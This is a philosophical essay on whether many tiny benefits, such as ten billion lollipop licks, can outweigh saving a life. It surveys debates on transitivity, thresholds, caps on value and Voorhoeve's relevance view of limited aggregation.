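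Such an opponent can also say that rejecting the lollipops does not require imagining ten billion people, because they think the numbers do not matter here. Someone with that conviction would give the same answer for a thousand licks as for a trillion, but so would someone who cannot feel the difference between those numbers. We therefore can't tell from polls about the end comparison which of the two explains a person's answer.

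Another line of research casts doubt on the steps. Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, tested whether people use a shortcut when choosing whom to help. If two options look similar in one respect and different in another, people who use the shortcut ignore the respect in which they look similar. The researchers asked 82 people, mostly students, which of two groups of patients the health service should treat. Treatment restored everyone to perfect health, which counted as 1 on a scale where death is 0. Three of the options were:

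| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 48 | 27 | 19 |
| Health before treatment | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gain for each patient | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Total gain | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.47 |

Option B helps people who are worse off than those in A and does slightly more good in total, so every standard theory of distributive justice favours it. Yet 58 per cent preferred A to B, 54 per cent preferred B to C, and only 42 per cent preferred A to C, so majority voting would produce a cycle. One person chose A because "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem", although a gain of 0.09 is nearly twice a gain of 0.05. The shortcut best matched about two-fifths of the participants.

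The same shortcut is tempting in the lollipop chain, since neighbouring harms look alike and the numbers differ greatly. Temkin could answer, as he does about the bald man, that someone can accept a step without treating a small difference as no difference. Some participants evidently did treat it that way, but this does not make the steps wrong. In the experiment, the larger group was less than twice the size of the smaller one. If option A had contained 480 patients, its total gain would have been 24, and it would also have been the better option on most standard theories. Since a defender of the chain can add as many people as each step requires, careful weighing and the shortcut can lead to the same answer.

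Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest that the shortcut can also work in favour of the few. They discuss a survey in which most senior Canadian health professionals preferred giving 500 cancer patients twenty more years each to giving 10,000 patients one more year each, although both options provide 10,000 years. People may be comparing the options one patient at a time, which makes twenty years look like a large difference and one year like almost none. Similarly, someone who considers the lollipop case person by person sees an enormous difference for the victim and almost none for anyone else, and may ignore all ten billion licks. This would undermine the end comparison as well as the steps, but the researchers say the idea needs further experiments.

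## The answer that no number of lollipops is enough

Those who think no number of lollipops could be enough can give up transitivity or reject a step of the chain. A third proposal, the relevance view, limits which people's claims we may add together. Its main defender thinks it does not require giving up transitivity.

### Giving up transitivity

"Better than" works like "taller than" if each outcome has a certain amount of goodness. On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, that amount depends only on features of the outcome itself. In *Reply to Persson* (2014), Temkin explains that his version also assumes a number, or a range of numbers, can represent that goodness. If saving a life scores 100 and ten billion licks score 40, those scores stay the same whatever the alternative is. "Better than" is then transitive because "greater than" is.

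On the rival Essentially Comparative View, how good an outcome is can depend on the alternative. The number of people matters a great deal when the alternative to saving a life is sparing ten people quadriplegia, but it may not matter at all when the alternative is giving ten billion people one lick of a lollipop each. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, compares this to love, since John can love Mary and Mary can love Tim without John loving Tim.

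Some comparative principles do produce cycles. *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta 2014) discusses one that gives priority to people who exist in both outcomes being compared. Suppose each outcome contains only two people. Ann thrives and Bob struggles in the first, Bob thrives and Cara struggles in the second, and Cara thrives and Ann struggles in the third. The principle ranks the second above the first because it is better for Bob, the third above the second because it is better for Cara, and the first above the third because it is better for Ann. But the same people exist in every lollipop outcome, and Temkin agrees with Horta that such principles do not explain the chain. The case for comparative value in the lollipop example therefore has to rest on the disputed judgments about lives and licks.

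Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that "better than" could be transitive even if value is comparative. If value depends on which options are available, we should test transitivity with a fixed set of options. Temkin compares the outcomes two at a time. He judges that A2 is better than A1 when only those two are available, and that A1 is better than A11 when only those two are. These judgments don't settle how the outcomes rank when all eleven are available, and that ranking may contain no cycle.

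However, Temkin says in his reply to Horta that different factors may count in different comparisons even within a single context, which would allow a cycle among all eleven. Also, none of the ten steps seems less plausible when an impartial observer looks at the whole table at once.

If there is a cycle, someone who follows it can keep paying and gain nothing. Suppose a donor decides which group in the table gets its benefit, and will pay a pound for any improvement. The donor starts with A1, pays to exchange it for A2, and reaches A11 after ten payments. Since A1 is better than A11, the donor then pays an eleventh pound to return to A1. Philosophers call this a money pump.

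Temkin replies that the donor is following a bad rule. People who always take the best option immediately in front of them would never give up smoking or study for an exam. Handfield accepts this in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, but asks what rule should replace it. If the donor looks ahead and considers all eleven outcomes together, there is no best one to aim for, because each is worse than some other. Handfield's example is a chain of twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture to a very long-lasting mosquito bite. Someone who looks ahead in this way might as well choose the torture.

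Horta similarly objects that rejecting transitivity does not solve the problem. Temkin largely agrees, but answers that he is looking for the truth, which may be that some questions lack the answers we hoped for. That is a fair reply to a complaint about usefulness, but it is less comforting to someone who rejected transitivity in order to keep the judgment about the lollipops, because saving the life is no longer the best outcome when all eleven are available.

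Michael Huemer's dominance argument does not depend on choice. He imagines a hundred pains, each slightly milder than the one before but twice as long, running from E1, a year of horrific torture, to E100, 2^99 years of barely noticeable discomfort. Someone with Temkin's intuitions thinks that each pain is worse than the one before it, but that E1 is worse than E100. Huemer then compares all the odd-numbered pains with all the even-numbered ones.

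- Start with the odd-numbered pains and exchange E1 for E2, E3 for E4, and so on up to E99 for E100. Every exchange is for the worse, so the even-numbered pains are worse.
- Start with the even-numbered pains and exchange E100 for E1, E2 for E3, and so on up to E98 for E99. Every exchange is again for the worse, so the odd-numbered pains are worse.

Each collection is then worse than the other. The argument assumes only that replacing every part of a collection with something worse makes the whole collection worse, not that "worse than" is transitive.

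The lollipop version has eleven distant planets, one for each row of the table. Every planet moves down a row, except the planet with the licks, which moves to the top and saves a life instead. If the cycle is real, things have improved on every planet. But the universe still contains exactly one planet with each outcome, so an impartial observer has no reason to prefer the new arrangement. A defender of comparative value can reply that improving the parts doesn't always improve the whole. That is sometimes true when the parts affect the same people, as in Parfit's million choices between a year and a minute. It is much harder to see how it could be true of planets that never affect each other.

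Nebel's argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* also doesn't rely on transitivity. It uses the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. His most persuasive chain of lives starts with one that has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure gets slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain gets slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Both changes seem to make the life worse. The last life has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild discomfort. People who reject adding up mild experiences should think that the first life is bad and the last one good. But if the first is bad and each later life is worse than the one before, the last must be bad too.

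A similar argument applies to the lollipops, using the principle that anything better than something good is also good. If one person's death spares ten people quadriplegia, anyone who accepts the first step of the chain should think the outcome good on balance. It would be better if the death spared a hundred people paraplegia. Eight more improvements lead to one death and ten billion licks, so that outcome must also be good.

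Temkin questions principles of this kind with an example about hair. Suppose we repeatedly add many hairs to a head while making them slightly less evenly spread. Each change seems to make the head hairier, but eventually there is a bald spot six inches across, and Temkin thinks the head is then bald. So perhaps the test for being hairy differs from the test for being hairier. Nebel finds it incredible that a barely noticeable change in the spread of someone's hair could make them hairier than before but no longer hairy, however many hairs they gained. He adds that the matching attitudes would be strange, because someone would want one outcome and prefer a second to it, yet not want the second.

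Pummer's version of the chain, which compares every row with the death, raises a further problem. Temkin could say that the factors that count when we compare two neighbouring rows differ from those that count when we compare each row with the death, but Pummer still finds it very implausible to accept the steps of the original chain and reject those of his own. Someone who gives up transitivity to keep the judgment about the lollipops therefore also has to give up several other principles that are about as hard to doubt.

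### Breaking the chain

One can instead keep transitivity and reject a step. A slight difference in how bad something is then matters more than any difference in how much of it there is, which Pummer calls hypersensitivity. This can happen because the slight difference has unlimited weight, or because adding more people eventually matters little.

The first possibility requires a threshold. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose one based on what human beings need for basic activities such as friendship, learning and play. They place death, paralysis, a lost finger and a very bad case of flu above the threshold, and liver spots, hangovers and broken fingernails below it. On their view, no number of harms below the threshold can outweigh one above it. A mild headache falls above the threshold if it comes from a brain tumour, but below if it comes from eating ice cream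 too quickly.

This is a better reason for drawing a line than any fact about the word "bad", and a lick of a lollipop clearly falls below the line. But illnesses vary by degrees, and some case of flu is only just bad enough to interfere with basic activities. Preventing one such case would take priority over preventing a slightly milder one for every other person alive. Liao and Lim also prefer a version on which we may help either side when both have claims below the threshold, which has the odd result that we could spare one person a graze rather than a million people hangovers.

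The second possibility is that the total value of small pleasures has a cap. Suppose that *n* licks are together worth 1,000*n*/(*n* + 10 million) good days. The first few are worth about a ten-thousandth of a good day each, the value used earlier for a whole lollipop. Ten million are worth 500 good days and ten billion are worth 999, but no number of licks is worth 1,000, far fewer than the 18,250 good days that the victim loses. This view is consistent with transitivity, and the chain fails at the point where the cap starts to matter.

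Huemer objects that a cap makes the value of a benefit depend on people who have nothing to do with it. If the total value of lives has a cap, the value of a new child's life would depend on how many other people have lived and how well, so research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children. Similarly, the value of a lollipop today would depend on how many sweets the ancient Egyptians ate.

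Caps can also make an improvement count as a loss. Suppose that licks and feasts have separate caps. A trillion people get a lick and another trillion get a feast, so both totals are close to their caps. If we replace every lick with a feast, a trillion people are much better off and nobody is worse off. But the value of the licks disappears and the extra feasts add almost nothing, so the total falls. Huemer makes this point about populations with different levels of well-being. A single cap for all well-being avoids this result but leads to another. If two huge populations are both close to the cap, their totals barely differ, so even a little concern for equality makes it better for everyone to be equally badly off than for most people to be better off and nobody worse off.

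Pummer gives an example against a cap on the badness of long pains. Suppose you will die at once if a coin lands heads, but suffer years of pain and then die if it lands tails. Someone offers you a chocolate bar before you die if it lands heads, on condition that the pain lasts a million times longer if it lands tails. With such a cap, you should accept if the badness of the pain is already close enough to the limit. This is absurd. A cap on the value of licks is less absurd. It implies that once enough people have had a lick, preventing a single headache is better than giving licks to another trillion people, which many opponents of adding would happily accept.

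A less drastic way to block the argument is to say that some neighbouring outcomes in the chain are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Handfield thinks this is easier to accept than giving up transitivity, because many philosophers already accept that some values cannot be ranked. Nebel replies that something good must be better than anything comparable that is not good. Suppose again that one death sparing ten people quadriplegia is good on balance. If one death sparing a hundred people paraplegia is not worse, it must also be good. The same reasoning applies at each later step down to the licks, even if not every step is an improvement.

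Nebel suspects that the trouble comes from vagueness in several dimensions at once. A slight rise in blood sugar does not seem to make a healthy person unhealthy if their blood pressure improves greatly. But after enough of these trades, the person has perfect blood pressure and dangerously high blood sugar. One of the trades must have made them unhealthy, or at least we must reject the claim that none did, even if nobody can say which. Some step in the lollipop chain could fail in the same way. This seems the most defensible way to break the chain, but it does not show that we should reject a step. Nebel is open to the possibility that enough mild discomfort is worse than any period of agony.

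### Which claims count

The relevance view starts from people's claims to be helped rather than the value of outcomes. On Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should then satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

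Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, gives a reason for ignoring the weakest claims. People may put their own interests first up to a point. You may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat. If each of a billion people with sore throats ought to give way to the stranger, then everyone agrees about whom to help, and the number of sore throats does not change that. The same applies to ten billion people who would each like a lick of a lollipop.

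In three experiments with 383 people, Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* found that the intuitions behind the view are widespread. This fits Temkin's picture of common opinion better than the questionnaire about income did. But the limits participants set on favouring themselves did not significantly correlate with which claims they thought irrelevant when other people were at risk. Voorhoeve's reason may still be good, but it is probably not why most people reject the lollipops.

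In Voorhoeve's main example, we can save one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. He supposes that the considerable impairment is relevant to death and the very slight one is not, and that we should help the larger group whenever its claims are relevant.

| Available options | Whom to help |
|---|---|
| Death, considerable | The 10,000 |
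| Considerable, very slight | The billions |
| Death, very slight | The one |
| All three | The 10,000 |

Whether we should help the 10,000 or the billions therefore depends on whether we could have saved the one person, even though we would not save that person in either case. Liao and Lim report an example from Norcross in which we are on our way to help the people with the larger impairments when a boulder blocks the path to the dying person. We should then turn round and help the people with the slight impairments instead.

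The first three rows of the table look like a cycle, but Voorhoeve argues that they are not one if we describe the outcomes fully. Helping the billions when their claims are relevant is a different outcome from helping them when their claims are irrelevant. The ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. helping the billions when their claims are relevant
2. helping the 10,000
3. saving the one
4. helping the billions when their claims are irrelevant

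This ranking is transitive. Temkin objects that redescribing outcomes in this way loses what made transitivity so useful, which was that we could find the best option by comparing fixed alternatives two at a time. Now each alternative can change when another becomes available. Voorhoeve replies that the main point of transitivity is to avoid situations where every option is worse than some other, and that his method avoids them. We can still compare options in pairs once we know which claims are relevant.

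Voorhoeve's reply works for choices. The relevance view rules out letting someone die to provide the licks, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will be saved. If all eleven groups in the lollipop table need help and claims are relevant down to the ninth row, the best option is to spare 100 million people a day of migraine.

It may also fail to answer Temkin's question, which is about which outcome is better. Frances Kamm, whose work inspired much of this literature, thinks it would disrespect the dying person to help the billions instead, and Liao and Lim limit their claims to what we ought to do. But if the licks and the death occurred together by natural chance, nobody would be disrespecting anyone, and the observer could still ask which outcome is better. To answer that, one has to add that satisfying irrelevant claims at the expense of a much stronger one makes the outcome itself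 worse.

Patrick Tomlin raises another problem, which Liao and Lim describe. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose that a claim against death has a strength of 9.5, one against severe impairment 1, and one against mild impairment 0.1. Ten people with severe impairments then outweigh one dying person, by 10 to 9.5. Now add ten people with mild impairments to each group. The ten added to the dying person's group count, because they compete only with severe impairments, and they raise that group's total to 10.5. The ten added to the other group do not count, because they compete with a death, so that group's total stays at 10. Adding the same claims to both groups has changed whom we should help. A fixed threshold avoids this result, because a claim's relevance then does not depend on who is in the other group.

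Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, adds uncertainty. One person on island A will die without your medicine, a thousand people on B will each lose an arm, and a million on C will each lose a finger. On the relevance view, with suitable assumptions, you should save B rather than A, C rather than B, and A rather than C. In thick fog, you are equally likely to be near A with B further away, near B with C further away, or near C with A further away, and you cannot reach the third island. Wherever you are, the view favours the more distant island, even though the people there will have a stressful wait. But whether you always go to the nearer island or always to the more distant one, every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue, and going to the nearer island spares them the wait. Everyone would therefore want you to go to the nearer one. Unlike the lottery with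 a billion licks, this argument does not require anyone to accept a risk of death for a small benefit.

Defenders of the view can judge claims by people's prospects and go to the nearer island, or by what will actually happen and go to the further one. Either way they give up an attractive principle. Some accept drawbacks of this kind. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* answers a related objection from Joe Horton by accepting that if two groups each lose to another group, the two losing groups combined can still beat the two winning groups combined.

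*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a recent draft by Patrick Wu, raises what may be the most serious objection for the lollipops, because it concerns value before anyone has to choose. Wu asks how much it matters if a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros) each wait a few extra minutes for a show. We can similarly ask how good it is for a vast number of people to each get a lick if nobody dies.

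One answer is that how much the total matters depends on the alternatives, as the Essentially Comparative View allows. Wu finds this baffling, since a leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table whatever it would cost to fix either. Another answer is that the total matters enormously. But then our feeling that it doesn't is badly wrong, so we have less reason to trust the feeling that a life must come first. The last answer, which Wu prefers, is that the total matters very little. Since no stronger claim competes with the delays or the licks, he thinks the best explanation is that what happens to different people never adds up at all. He compares this to sprinting, where two slow runners do not have a combined ability that could beat Usain Bolt.

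Wu's last step is too quick, because a cap would also explain why the total matters little. A defender of the relevance view could accept that the licks are enormously good in total and rely on Voorhoeve's argument that nobody may put a lick before a stranger's life, which does not depend on how large the total feels. But that argument supports only a conclusion about whom we should help, and leaves open whether the world with the lollipops is better.
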